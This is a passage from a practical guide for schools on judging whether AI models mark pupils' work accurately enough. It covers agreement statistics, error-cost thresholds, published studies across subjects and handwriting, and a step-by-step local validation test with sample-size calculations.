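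| Describing a picture, two marks, pupils learning English | Correlation 0.82 | Casabianca and colleagues |
| Grade 6 summaries of a text on ancient civilisations | Correlation 0.69 | Liu and colleagues, from an earlier study |
| Middle-school science explanations, five levels | QWK 0.90, the target that markers had to reach | Liu and colleagues |

The markers agreed far better on some of the five short-answer questions than on others, even though all five came from the same test, so a single figure for "short answers" would be of little use to a science department. QWK was lowest on the one-mark questions, partly because of how it behaves on short scales.

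ETS lists common errors that make markers disagree, including the halo effect (one good feature colours the marker's view of the whole essay), drift in standards over time, and the influence of scripts the marker has just read. Testing programmes train and monitor their markers to limit these errors. A teacher marking thirty books with a mark scheme written that morning has had no such training or monitoring, and will probably agree with a colleague less closely than trained markers do with each other. The department can measure this agreement by having two teachers mark the same batch without seeing each other's marks.

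Low agreement between markers also limits how well any model can appear to do. The correlation between a model and a single marker equals the model's correlation with the true score multiplied by the square root of the correlation between two markers. If two markers correlate at 0.53, a model that correlated perfectly with the true score would correlate at only √0.53 = 0.73 with either of them. When ETS finds human agreement of around 0.30 or less, it suspects that the markers cannot use the rubric properly. A school with agreement that low would have reason to rewrite its mark scheme before testing a model with it.

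### Is matching the teacher enough?

Williamson cites researchers who want accuracy on short answers to reach at least human level. This is a sensible minimum, but it has several weaknesses as a sufficient condition. The argument for treating it as sufficient is that schools already accept teachers' marks, errors included, so it seems unfair to ask more of a model that agrees with the teacher as closely as a second teacher would.

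Agreement between a teacher and a model cannot reveal errors that both make. If a teacher marks 5 answers in every 100 wrongly, a model that makes only the same five mistakes would agree with the teacher on all 100, while a perfect model would agree on only 95. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* makes the general point that agreement statistics cannot establish the amount or type of inaccuracy. To find shared errors, someone has to slowly recheck a sample of the answers on which the teacher and the model agreed against the mark scheme.

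A model can also make mistakes that no teacher would. Two people usually disagree because of some quirk of one of them, but a person and a model may also differ systematically, so ETS does not treat the two kinds of disagreement as equivalent. Williamson gives the example of a system that bases its mark on only the first half of an answer. On a set of mostly short answers, this would barely lower the agreement figure, but a pupil who makes the main point in the last paragraph would get a badly wrong mark.

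The scale of use matters too. Suppose 300 schools set the pondweed question and one teacher in ten accepts a lit splint. Pupils in about 30 schools get an undeserved mark. If all 300 schools use the same model with the same prompt, and it accepts a lit splint, pupils in every school get the undeserved mark, and comparing results between schools will not reveal the error. David Williamson, quoted in the Ofqual paper, described the move from human to automated marking as exchanging random error for systematic error. He thought this could be worthwhile because people can find and correct a systematic error. Adding one line to the mark scheme would fix the splint error in all 300 schools, but somebody has to notice it first. A language model whose marks vary between runs also adds some random error.

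The human baseline is therefore best used as a minimum, but it is a poor one where teachers hardly agree with each other. On the short-answer question where teachers' QWK was 0.53, a model just under 0.10 lower would have a QWK of about 0.43.

### Why agreement does not establish validity

Ofqual's paper lists four claims a developer could make about automated marks: that they predict human marks, complement them, replicate them with all their faults, or improve on them. Agreement figures alone support only the first claim, which does not specify how the model arrives at its marks. The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* explains that trained scoring models typically use whatever features of an answer best approximate the human scores, rather than comparing the answer with the rubric directly. A prompted language model is given the mark scheme, but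 agreement figures cannot show that the model applies it.

The quality of the human marks also limits what a model's agreement with them can show. If a teacher gives credit for neat sentences in a test of scientific understanding, a model that agrees with the teacher will repeat the error. In ETS's set of five short-answer questions, scores on the question where human markers agreed least also had a correlation of only 0.35 with scores on the multiple-choice part of the test. That question may have measured something the multiple-choice questions missed, or it may not have measured anything well. Even perfect agreement between a model and the human markers would not show which explanation is right.

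So a school needs another kind of evidence. It can check whether pupils who do well on the model's marks also do well on other work in the same topic. It can also compare the model with crude scoring methods. Zhao and Li used scores based on answer length and on words shared with a reference answer, and the language models did better than all of these. The models are therefore unlikely to have been rewarding only length or keywords, though either could still have influenced their marks.

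Pupils may also write differently once they know that software is marking their work. Williamson and colleagues thought that researchers had largely ignored this. A Year 8 class could learn to answer every question on gases with "it relights a glowing splint, turns limewater milky and burns with a squeaky pop". If the scheme has no rule about lists, the model may award the mark because the list contains the right phrase. Agreement figures from last year's answers would not show this problem, because pupils wrote those answers for their teacher.

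### Deriving a threshold from the cost of errors

Since no published number fits a classroom, a department has to derive its own, and it can start from the harm that each kind of error does. Let F be the number of wrong answers credited per 100 answers, R the number of right answers refused, and c and d the harm done by one error of each kind. Then

harm per 100 answers = cF + dR.

For a quiz, the department might count a wrongly refused mark as 1 unit of harm and an undeserved mark as 3, because undeserved credit did harm in both settings of the university experiment by Li and colleagues, and pupils seldom report it. These weights are a judgement, and another department could reasonably count an undeserved mark as 2 or 5.

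The department also needs a limit, and its own marking is a natural place to look for one. Suppose careful re-marking shows that its teachers, working at their normal speed, credit 3 wrong answers and refuse 3 right ones in every 100. That is 3 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 12 units, and the threshold becomes

3F + R ≤ 12.

The model from the harder quiz, with four errors of each kind, has a weighted error total of 16 and fails despite its 92% agreement. A model that credited one wrong answer and marked eight right answers wrong would pass with a total of 11, although its agreement would be only 91%. A school where pupils wait three weeks for their marks could defend a somewhat higher limit, because late marking also does harm. This method is suitable only when errors are scattered. If the model marks the same correct phrase wrong every time, the department should change the mark scheme and test again, whatever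 the total.

ETS advises stakeholders to agree on the thresholds before the evaluation, so that nobody picks a number just because the model reached it. A department that already likes a tool has particular reason to write down its threshold before testing it.

In a placement test, marking errors do nearly all their harm by moving pupils across the cut score. Casabianca and colleagues studied this using 11,532 pupils' answers to a test that helps American schools decide who needs support with English. They altered the automated scores on one two-mark question and recalculated each pupil's performance level. In the shortest version of the test, worth 23 marks, the unaltered scores put about 1% of pupils at a different level from the one that human marking gave. Raising all the automated scores on that question by a fixed amount put almost 8% of pupils at a different level, even though the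 question's QWK was still 0.78, above the usual threshold of 0.70.

Now suppose the department chooses its top maths set with a test of 40 one-mark questions and a cut score of 32. The quiz limit of 12 units per 100 answers allows 4.8 units for 40 answers. If the department thinks wrongly missing the top set is 100 times as bad as losing one quiz mark, a pupil who deserves a place should have at most a 4.8% risk of missing it. Suppose also that a pupil deserves exactly 32, and that the model's errors are independent and equally likely on right and wrong answers.

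| Share of marks the model gets wrong | Chance that this pupil misses the top set |
|---|---|
| 5% | 68% |
| 1% | 26% |
| 0.15% (about 1 in 650) | Just under 5% |

Most errors lower this pupil's score, as they do any high scorer's. The risk falls quickly with distance from the cut. If 5% of marks are wrong, a pupil who deserves 36 has about a 3% chance of missing the set.

Trained markers disagree far too often on open questions for anyone to expect an accuracy of 99.85%. The teachers in this example, who get 6 marks in 100 wrong, would do no better than the model at the cut score. Two people should therefore mark each paper near the cut score without seeing each other's marks, and the department should look at more than one test before it decides.

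## Choosing what to hand over: how well models mark different kinds of work

Once a department has set a threshold, it then has to find tasks on which a model is likely to meet it. The most useful single test for a British school is the GCSE benchmark Fox and colleagues published in June 2026, because it covers several kinds of work and measures how closely examiners agree when they mark the same answers.

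### Five GCSE subjects, marked twice

Two qualified examiners independently marked each of 32,534 answers to 328 questions from Medly's mock exams. Commercial models marked the same answers using a one-line prompt and the mark scheme, with step-by-step reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Fox and colleagues averaged each model's agreement (QWK) with the two examiners and compared the result with the examiners' agreement with each other. Questions worth more marks carried more weight, as they do in a pupil's grade.

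| Subject | Answers | Share with handwriting | Best model | QWK, model with examiners | QWK, examiner with examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English language | 899 | 0% | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Maths | 6,013 | 44% | Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Biology, chemistry and physics | 25,622 | 9% | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 |

In every row, the best model agreed with the examiners more closely than they agreed with each other. This is possible because a comparison of two examiners includes the slips of both, while a steady model adds few. By the formula in the previous section, even a perfect model would correlate with a single examiner at only 0.81 in English, 0.92 in maths and 0.83 in science. If QWK behaves roughly like a correlation here, the best models scored below a perfect model by about 0.06 in English and maths and 0.09 in science. The best model's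 large lead in English therefore comes mostly from the examiners' disagreement about essays. In maths, where examiners hardly disagree, even a perfect model could have exceeded their agreement with each other by only 0.08.

Most models reached the examiners' level in maths and science, but they differed more in maths than in science, and Google's models did better in maths than OpenAI's. Even the best maths model's lead could be nil, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.00 to 0.04. On essays, the models differed most clearly in severity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemma 4 26B were the harshest, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to the examiners' average. Price did not reliably indicate how well a model marked. Marking 1,000 papers cost between $1 and $120, and Haiku 4.5 did better on English than the much more expensive Opus 4.8. Google, OpenAI and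 Anthropic have all released stronger models since.

The results warrant caution because all three researchers work for Medly, the English result rests on eight questions, and pupils wrote their "handwritten" answers on a screen rather than on paper that had to be scanned. They are also broken down only by subject, so a good average could hide poor marking of six-mark explanations or hand-drawn diagrams.

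Medly also chose answers from across the whole range of attainment, which makes a high QWK easier to reach. Suppose a model's marks typically differ from a teacher's by 1.5, with no difference on average. In a year group where both sets of marks have a standard deviation of 3, QWK is 1 − 1.5² / (3² + 3²) = 0.88. In a single teaching set with a standard deviation of 1.5, errors of the same size give 1 − 1.5² / (1.5² + 1.5²) = 0.50. A school that tries a model on its top set will probably get a lower QWK than Medly did, and the QWK between two of its teachers will probably be lower there too.

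### Short factual answers

The claim that language models suit low-stakes marking comes largely from *Can Large Language Models Make the Grade?* (Henkel, Boxer and colleagues, 2024). The study used 1,710 answers to 12 history and science questions from Carousel, a British quiz platform. It gives the pupils' ages as 5 to 16, although the school stages it covers start at age 7. The researchers removed blank answers and exact copies of the model answer, so that every remaining answer needed some judgement. Two teachers marked each answer right or wrong, and a third settled disagreements.

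The teachers agreed on 87% of answers, with a kappa of 0.75. OpenAI's GPT-4, given a few marked examples, reached a kappa of 0.70 with the settled marks. The older GPT-3.5 reached only 0.45, mainly because it rejected about half of the correct answers. GPT-4's accuracy varied little with subject or age, and Henkel and colleagues concluded that it could be useful for low-stakes assessment.

The two kappas are not quite comparable. The teachers' kappa measures agreement between two teachers, while GPT-4's measures its agreement with marks that a third teacher had already revised, which should be easier to match. The study also used only twelve questions, and one of the researchers worked for Carousel. Still, the GCSE benchmark supports the main claim, having found examiner-level marking in more subjects and on longer answers, though with models far stronger than GPT-4. The American results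 below weaken the idea that accuracy hardly depends on the subject.

Models do not always reach a kappa of about 0.70 on short answers either. In the study by Zhao and Li, GPT, Qianwen and DeepSeek all fell short of 0.60. The question set, official labels and cutoff all differed from Carousel's, so the lower figures do not mean that models have got worse. Zhao and Li do not say which versions of the models they used.

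Each model in the study scored every answer three times, from 0 to 4 on five aspects, such as whether the pupil had named the right concepts and connected them correctly. DeepSeek was by far the most consistent model, but it was no more accurate. Two of its runs gave an answer exactly the same average score 72% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT. All three models were wrong on the same 89 answers. GPT got 154 wrong in total, so a school that used either of the other models to check it would have missed at least 58% of its errors. Averaging the three models' scores gave a kappa of 0.55, slightly worse than GPT alone.

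The models had particular trouble marking incomplete answers. On average they gave these 2.5 out of 4 and correct answers 3.1, so the two groups' scores overlap, but on a one-mark question the marker has to separate them.

*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) examines which answers models mark wrongly. In the study, 17 freely downloadable models sorted science answers into five categories, from correct to off-topic. The models had 0.8 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), small enough that a school might run one on its own computer and keep pupils' work in the building. Google's Gemma 3 12B, one of the more robust models, correctly labelled only 17% of the hardest fifth of answers in one question set. The score is so low partly because an answer counted as hard when many of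 the models got it wrong.

The answers that were hard to mark tended to differ in meaning from the reference answer, contradict it, or be unlike anything other pupils had written. Length made almost no difference. As answers got harder, the models marked more of them "partially correct", and they often marked incomplete answers as fully correct. None of these features strongly predicted difficulty, with correlations of about 0.3 at most, so a teacher cannot find every risky answer by looking for odd ones. The leading commercial models are much better than these 17, but may well be less accurate on the same kinds of answer.

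On the pondweed question, a model should have no trouble marking "it relights a glowing splint". A teacher should read an answer such as "a match that's nearly dead comes back to life", because the pupil has understood the test but used hardly any of the mark scheme's words.

### Mathematics with and without working

A school may not need a language model to mark questions whose answer is just a number. *Learning to Love Edge Cases in Formative Math Assessment* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 53,000 answers that people had typed into Rori, a free maths tutor on WhatsApp used mainly in Africa. The material was for grades 6 to 9, but most people using it at home were between 10 and 30 years old. Rori's rule-based marker was right 98.7% of the time. The researchers then compared several marking methods on 4,463 harder-to-mark answers.

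| Method | Accuracy | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the expected answer | 79% | 0.44 |
| Code that tidies the text and compares the mathematics | 96% | 0.90 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructions only | 94% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o with a few marked examples | 93% | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 97% | 0.93 |

Ordinary code marked nearly as well as the best prompt, took a fraction of the time and gave the same result on every run. The remaining errors mattered more than their number suggests. A separate program used the marks to estimate whether each student had mastered a lesson. It misjudged 6.9% of students when simple rules did the marking and 2.6% when the step-by-step prompt did.

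GPT-4o made two kinds of mistake that a school should treat differently. In a question about the value of the 7 in 4,170,348, it calculated 700,000, used that instead of the answer key in the prompt, and marked the student's correct answer of 70,000 as wrong. Later models are far better at arithmetic and should rarely do this. In another case, a student answered 3² + 3¹ with "=6+6 =12", which reaches the right total through wrong working. GPT-4o withheld the mark, while the human marker gave it. A better model cannot settle this disagreement, because the school has to decide whether to reward a correct total when the working is wrong.

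Marking pupils' working needs more judgement, and here the choice of model makes a large difference. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the team behind the Washington State marking pilot, tested models on state-test answers from Massachusetts. It used 822 answers to 166 questions from grades 3 to 10 (pupils aged about 8 to 16), all already scored by trained markers. Each model received the question, the official rubric, sample answers at different score levels and detailed instructions. The table gives the QWK with the official scores.

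| Model | Maths | Science | English: reading and analysis | English: writing and conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.87 | Not calculated | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

In maths, GPT-5 gave the official score to 84% of the answers it marked. Its QWK was close to the correlation of 0.95 to 0.97 that the state reports between its own markers. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the official score to only 54%, but it was nearly always within one mark. Both models now have stronger successors, and the GCSE benchmark tested some of them.

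However, GPT-5's figures overstate how well it marks, because it returned a usable score for only 273 of the 332 maths answers and 158 of the 262 science answers. Tian and colleagues suspect that models fail more often on long or complicated answers, so the missing ones may have been the hardest. A teacher would have to notice the missing scores and mark those answers by hand, a problem that a demonstration on three tidy examples would not reveal. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Colleague AI, the software used in the Washington pilot.

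Longer proofs are harder still for models to mark, though the evidence is limited and comes from universities. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude mark 28 undergraduate exams with seven open questions. These included models that were recent at the time, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The highest correlation between any model's totals and the human totals was 0.58. With so few scripts the figure is uncertain, but it does not support letting a model rank pupils on their proofs.

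### Essays and other extended answers

In the Massachusetts table, GPT-5 was the best of the four models at marking maths, but its scores for writing had little to do with the markers'. Its PRMSE for writing was 0.23, not much better than giving every pupil the average mark. GPT-5.5, a newer model, did far better on Medly's essays, but the tasks, rubrics and pupils were also different, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the change of model.

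Models also tend to avoid the ends of the scale. The models in Massachusetts inflated scores and tended not to give zeros, even when instructed not to mark leniently. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) describes a test of three leading systems, including the versions of Claude and ChatGPT current that April, on more than 750 undergraduate essays. The systems matched the human degree class only about half the time and often misjudged the best and worst work. A degree class is a much broader judgement than a comment on a Year 9 essay, and much more depends on it. But a weak writer who always gets middling marks may not get the help that a low mark would have prompted.

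Factual essays have clearer right answers. *Evaluating Open-Ended High-Stakes Examinations with LLMs* (Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 1,016 answers from Finland's school-leaving exam in geography, taken after 12 years of schooling. Candidates described three types of rainfall, usually in 100 to 200 words. GPT-4o came within two points of the official mark, out of 15, on 75% of answers and was badly wrong on 3%. In some cases it spotted the right keyword but misread how the candidate had used it. When the researchers first translated the Finnish answers into English, the share within two points rose to 85%. GPT-4o is now an old model, but results from English still may not apply to pupils at a school that teaches in Welsh or Irish.

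All of these systems give a mark directly. No More Marking's *Can you find the AI howler?* reports that models made plain errors when the company asked them to do this, and compares the errors to a referee missing an obvious handball. The company now asks models for a different kind of decision.

### Choosing the better of two scripts

In comparative judgement, a judge reads two scripts and chooses the better one, without a mark scheme. After many such choices, software can place all the scripts on one scale. The usual statistical model gives each script a quality score and assumes that

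P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁽ᵃ⁻ᵇ⁾),

where a and b are the scores of scripts A and B. Two equally good scripts each win half the time, and a script that is one unit better wins 73% of the time. The software looks for the scores that best fit the choices. The method worked well before AI. According to Staufenberg, in *New method of exams marking ‘could transform’ teacher workload*, Ofqual found that people judging exam essays this way were as reliable as double markers.

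No More Marking has run comparative judgement with about 2,000 schools over ten years and added AI judges in 2025. Its system turns each handwritten script into text before judging it. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could ‘revolutionise’ assessment* reports that in the first large trial, the AI judged every pair twice because a model can favour a script based on its position in the pair. The company recommends that the AI make 90% of the decisions and teachers the other 10%. It does not name the models in its accounts of the trials.

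That trial covered 5,251 Year 7 pupils in 44 schools. The AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions, while in the previous Year 7 assessment human judges had agreed with each other 87% of the time. A later assessment covered about 70,000 pieces from Years 7 to 9 in 177 schools. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that the AI agreed with 83% of 133,983 human decisions. Most of the disagreements involved scripts of similar quality, where human judges often disagree too. The human chose a script that was more than 80 points worse, on a scale running from about 300 to 700, in only 324 cases.

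Results for history were weaker. In *Why teachers are embracing No More Marking's AI tool*, Davies quotes a figure of 77% for a Year 7 history pilot, against about 85% for writing assessments. This may be because a history essay can be fluent but wrong, which could be harder to judge by comparing essays, though one pilot cannot establish the reason.

In these percentages, No More Marking counts a teacher as agreeing with the AI when the script the teacher preferred also has the higher final score. That score pools many AI judgements, so it should be steadier than any one of them. It also seems to include some human decisions, which would raise the agreement slightly. The company has other evidence that the scale measures something real. In the 2025 trial, scores for 2,297 pupils correlated at 0.65 with their scores from the previous September, compared with 0.58 between two earlier rounds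 of human judging. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), who both help lead the company, report that AI scores rise with age along the curve that researchers expect. They also say that the AI still struggles with responses unlike its training data, and that they have not yet tested it systematically against pupils who try to trick it.

Christodoulou and Wheadon attribute most of the biggest disagreements between teachers and the AI to teachers who clicked the wrong button or let bad handwriting sway them. That is plausible, and one teacher who reviewed such a decision agreed. But No More Marking does not describe these reviews as blind, and a teacher who knows what the AI chose may be more likely to defer to it. The company also sells the service, and quoted schools £700 plus VAT for one round of GCSE mocks. Its trials are unusually large, but no independent test of comparable size exists yet.

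A ranking that puts Amira's story above Ben's also doesn't show whether either deserves a pass or what Ben should practise. To connect rankings to exam-board standards, No More Marking piloted Double Marker in 14 schools in summer 2026. The AI ranked Year 10 English mocks, and teachers marked a sample with the official mark scheme, without seeing the AI's marks. Software then moved the AI's marks up or down to fit the teachers'. The company reports that heads of department found the results accurate, but its account gives no agreement figures. NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments* describes a different approach in New Zealand, where a trained model scores the national writing assessment and people check results near the pass boundary.

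### Handwritten scripts

Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model marked photographs of handwritten maths from two university courses. Its overall accuracy was high. Most of its errors came from misreading the page, and few came from misusing the rubric. Stronger reasoning alone would not fix the misreadings.

A school can measure how often misreading changes a mark. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten science and engineering work by university students, calculates the share of reading errors that lead to a marking error. It used GPT-5.1 as the marker throughout, so that differences in the results came from the reading stage. Suppose a department checks 200 scanned answers and finds 20 misread words or symbols, five of which changed a mark. The share is 5 / 20 = 25%, and misreading alone has made 5 / 200 = 2.5% of the marks wrong. If the department allows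 about 5% of marks to be wrong, that is half its limit.

Teachers should keep marking circuit diagrams, graphs and geometrical constructions themselves until a trial on the school's own work shows that a model can mark them reliably. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 252 thermodynamics exams, in which GPT-4 was less reliable on hand-drawn diagrams than on mathematical derivations. GPT-4 also lost track when it had to apply more than a handful of rubric items at a time. Newer models read images much better, but the GCSE benchmark has no separate result for diagrams, so it doesn't show how much the marking of diagrams has improved.

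Young children's writing is probably the riskiest material. No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) covers nearly half a million pieces by pupils aged 5 to 16. The company admits that its AI sometimes "improves" writing when transcribing it, adding sense that the child did not put there, which can lead to a wrong judgement. It has a system for catching such errors and is developing better handwriting models. A user at one school said the problem was probably worst with infant writers. The school kept using the AI because the stakes were low and the workload had dropped, but it was considering limiting the AI to half of the judgements for its youngest pupils. The limit would also let staff see more of the children's writing, as they had seen very little while the AI did nearly all the judging.

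When a six-year-old writes "I wnt to the prk", the AI has a lot to fill in, and the missing letters are what a phonics teacher is trying to assess.

Transcription does have the advantage of hiding untidiness, which leads some examiners to mark work down. No More Marking now lets teachers switch between the original page and the AI's transcription. This helps with both problems if teachers look at the original when a sentence seems surprisingly fluent.

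### What mark schemes, examples and added context change

The evidence suggests that teachers should spend their time on the mark scheme rather than on polishing the prompt. In the Carousel study, adding marked examples raised GPT-4's kappa only from 0.68 to 0.70. In the Rori study, adding examples lowered GPT-4o's kappa from 0.86 to 0.83. The model rejected more correct answers than before, even though all the examples showed correct answers. Given Medly's single line of instruction and a proper mark scheme, newer models reached the examiners' level.

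GPT-4o marked maths better when asked to reason step by step, but each answer took about four times as long. When Henkel and colleagues had it mark a smaller sample ten times this way, its kappa with human labels ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, a wider spread than with plain instructions. Medly's models did well with little or no reasoning, so a school can reasonably start without it and add it for questions the model marks poorly.

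Instructions about generosity have a stronger effect. Sapkota and Murshed first used a strict prompt that demanded full justification, found the marking too harsh, and then wrote one that gave credit for valid but imperfect reasoning. The average error per question fell for all six models, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from 2.48 points to 1.88. But the correlation between that model's totals and the lecturers' totals also dropped, from 0.58 to 0.34, so it had become worse at telling stronger students from weaker ones. A department that adjusts a prompt until the average looks right could cause the same problem without noticing.

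More detail in a mark scheme is not always better. Tian and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yoshida in which three of four models scored essays as accurately with a simplified rubric as with a detailed one, and the other did worse with the detailed one. They also cite work on programming assignments in which rubrics written for a particular question did much better than general ones. Both findings make sense if a model benefits from knowing what earns marks on a particular question and gains little from long descriptions of quality. For example, an explicit ruling on whether to accept a lit splint helps a model mark a doubtful answer more than "Shows good understanding of gas tests" does.

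Tian and colleagues call their approach "context engineering", meaning that they choose everything the model sees as well as the wording of the request. They prepare the question, rubric, sample answers and answer key once, and attach them to every pupil's work. This is sensible, because a model that worked out a new answer key for each pupil could hold classmates to different standards. The models did well in maths with this material, but the study had no comparison group without it, so we cannot tell how much it helped. The poor results for writing show that a full rubric and sample answers are not always enough.

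Marking ten real answers before using the model takes little effort and lets a teacher find out which rulings the mark scheme needs, such as how to mark the student's "=6+6 =12".

### How strong the evidence is for each task

The table ranks tasks by how well the evidence supports letting a model give a first mark in low-stakes school work, with the best-supported tasks at the top. The order is a judgement, and results from a school's own pupils should outweigh it.

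| Task | Strength of evidence | Main sources | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed numerical answers | Strong, but ordinary code does almost as well | Henkel and colleagues on Rori | Correct answers in an unexpected form |
| Typed short factual answers | Strong for common answers, weaker for unusual ones | Henkel and colleagues on Carousel; Fox and colleagues; Zhao and Li; Cong and colleagues | Half-right answers; errors that several models share |
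| School maths with working, typed or written on screen | Fairly strong | Fox and colleagues; Tian and colleagues | Partial credit; large differences between models |
| Ranking secondary pupils' writing by comparison | Moderate: very large trials, all run by the seller | No More Marking | No mark or next step without further work |
| Essay marks from a mark scheme | Mixed | Fox and colleagues; Tian and colleagues | Harsh or generous models; marks that avoid the extremes |
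| Extended answers in history and geography | Limited | Davies; Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra | Keywords taken out of context |
| Scanned handwritten maths | Limited, mostly from universities | Levine and colleagues | Misread symbols and words |
| Hand-drawn diagrams | Weak | *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* | Misread drawings |
| Young children's handwritten work | Weak, with known problems | No More Marking | Transcriptions that improve the child's writing |

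## Testing the model on a school's own pupils, and for fairness

A school that has picked a well-supported task still doesn't know how well a model will mark its own pupils' work. Published results vary a lot. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) brought together 65 studies and found generally moderate to good agreement, but the results were mixed. A model can do well on a company's mock exams and badly on a department's homework because the questions differ, the pupils are younger, the answers are on paper or the mark scheme leaves more to judgement. The supplier may also have changed the model since the study.

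The pupils' age and the prompt can greatly affect how well a model marks. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, tested three models on 541 essays by American pupils in grades 3 and 4, aged about 8 to 10. When the prompt contained the rubric and an instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4o's agreement with a trained marker (QWK) was only 0.46. It rose to 0.72 when the prompt also described the age group and included five marked essays, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.30 to 0.69. Two trained markers reached 0.91 agreement with each other on the 57 essays they both marked.

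In the GCSE benchmark, newer models given a one-line prompt matched examiners on teenagers' essays. A primary school that relied on that result could badly misjudge its 8-year-olds' work. Williamson concludes that evidence for AI marking has to be specific to the pupils, the type of question and the knowledge or skill being tested. That conclusion is about high-stakes qualifications, but a quiz also needs specific evidence, though less of it.

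### Running the test

These steps suit a question or short quiz that a department sets every year.

1. Write down the threshold, and what will count as a serious error, before anyone sees a result. Then number last year's answers, remove the names and let a spreadsheet pick 200 at random. Scan them if the model will have to read scans.
2. Add about 20 rare or odd answers, such as a blank page, a right answer in unexpected words and an answer that runs into the margin. Report these separately, because they would distort the percentages.
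3. Have two teachers mark every answer blind, so that neither sees the other's marks or the model's. Their agreement is the human baseline.
4. Let the teachers settle their differences by going back to the mark scheme, still without seeing the model's marks.
5. Run the model three to five times on every answer, with the prompt and software that teachers will use.
6. Compare the model's marks with the settled marks, count undeserved and wrongly refused marks, and check the result against the threshold.
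7. Read every serious disagreement. Sometimes the teachers will turn out to be wrong, or the scheme will not cover the answer. Read 20 agreements as well, to look for errors that the teachers and the model share.
8. Revise the mark scheme and test again on answers that nobody has used yet.

The test on fresh answers is necessary because a department that adds a ruling for each of the model's errors could reach 100% on the old 200 answers without improving the marking of next year's. The result on fresh answers is therefore the one that belongs in the safety case.

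The test also has to match how teachers will use the model. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026), a study of university software courses, found that models gave significantly different marks when they marked answers one after another in the same conversation than when they marked each one separately. If a department tests the model one answer at a time, the results may therefore not apply when a teacher pastes in a whole class set at once.

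The wording of the instructions can also affect the marks. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), which covers two university computing exams, reports severe under-marking that a test with a single prompt would have missed. A department can try two or three versions of its instructions. If the marks differ widely, it should find out why before adopting any version. If they agree, all the teachers should use the same saved prompt.

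Pupils may later write answers aimed at the marker instead of the question, and last year's answers cannot show whether they will.

### What 200 answers can establish

Suppose the model agrees with the settled marks on 184 of 200 answers, or 92%. Another random 200 would give a slightly different figure. The 95% interval, a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

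where p is the observed agreement, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96. Here it runs from about 87% to 95%.

If the model makes no serious errors on the 200 test answers, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.5%, because a model with that rate would mark 200 answers without a serious error about 5% of the time (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For a year group of 180 pupils taking a ten-question quiz, a 1.5% rate would mean about 27 serious errors.

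| Answers tested | 95% interval if agreement is 92% | Highest plausible rate of serious errors if the test finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 81% to 97% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 85% to 96% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 87% to 95% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 90% to 94% | 0.3% |
| 2,000 | 91% to 93% | 0.15% |

The uncertainty is greater for undeserved marks, because only wrong answers can receive them. If 40 of the 200 answers are wrong and the model credits 8 of those, the true share of wrong answers it credits could be from about 10% to 35%.

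Sampling error also affects the weighted limit from the earlier section, 3F + R ≤ 12. Suppose that in 200 answers the model credits two wrong ones and refuses ten right ones. Per 100 answers, that is 3 × 1 + 5 = 8 units of harm, which is under the limit. If the errors are independent, the standard error is (100/n)√(9a + b), where n is the number of answers, a the number of undeserved marks and b the number wrongly refused. Here it is 0.5 × √28 = 2.6, which gives a 95% interval from about 3 to 13. The model has probably passed, but a true value above 12 is still possible. With 1,000 answers and the same error rates, the interval would be about 6 to 10.

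A department has time to test the model on 200 short answers. At 15 seconds an answer, two teachers would each spend 50 minutes marking, plus perhaps an hour settling differences and reading the model's errors. That is reasonable for a quiz the whole department uses every year, but not for a task one teacher wrote that morning.

Essays take far longer to mark. If two teachers each mark the same 40 essays at five minutes an essay, they spend nearly seven hours in total. If the difference between the model's mark and the teachers' typically varies by 1.5 marks around its average, the school can estimate that average to within about half a mark from 40 essays. Even if the model makes no serious errors on those 40, its true rate of serious errors could still be 7%.

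Schools that share a question, mark scheme, prompt and model can pool their answers. However, pupils who had the same teacher often use the same phrases, so their answers tend to cause the same errors. If m answers come from each school and errors within a school have a correlation of ρ, the sample is worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

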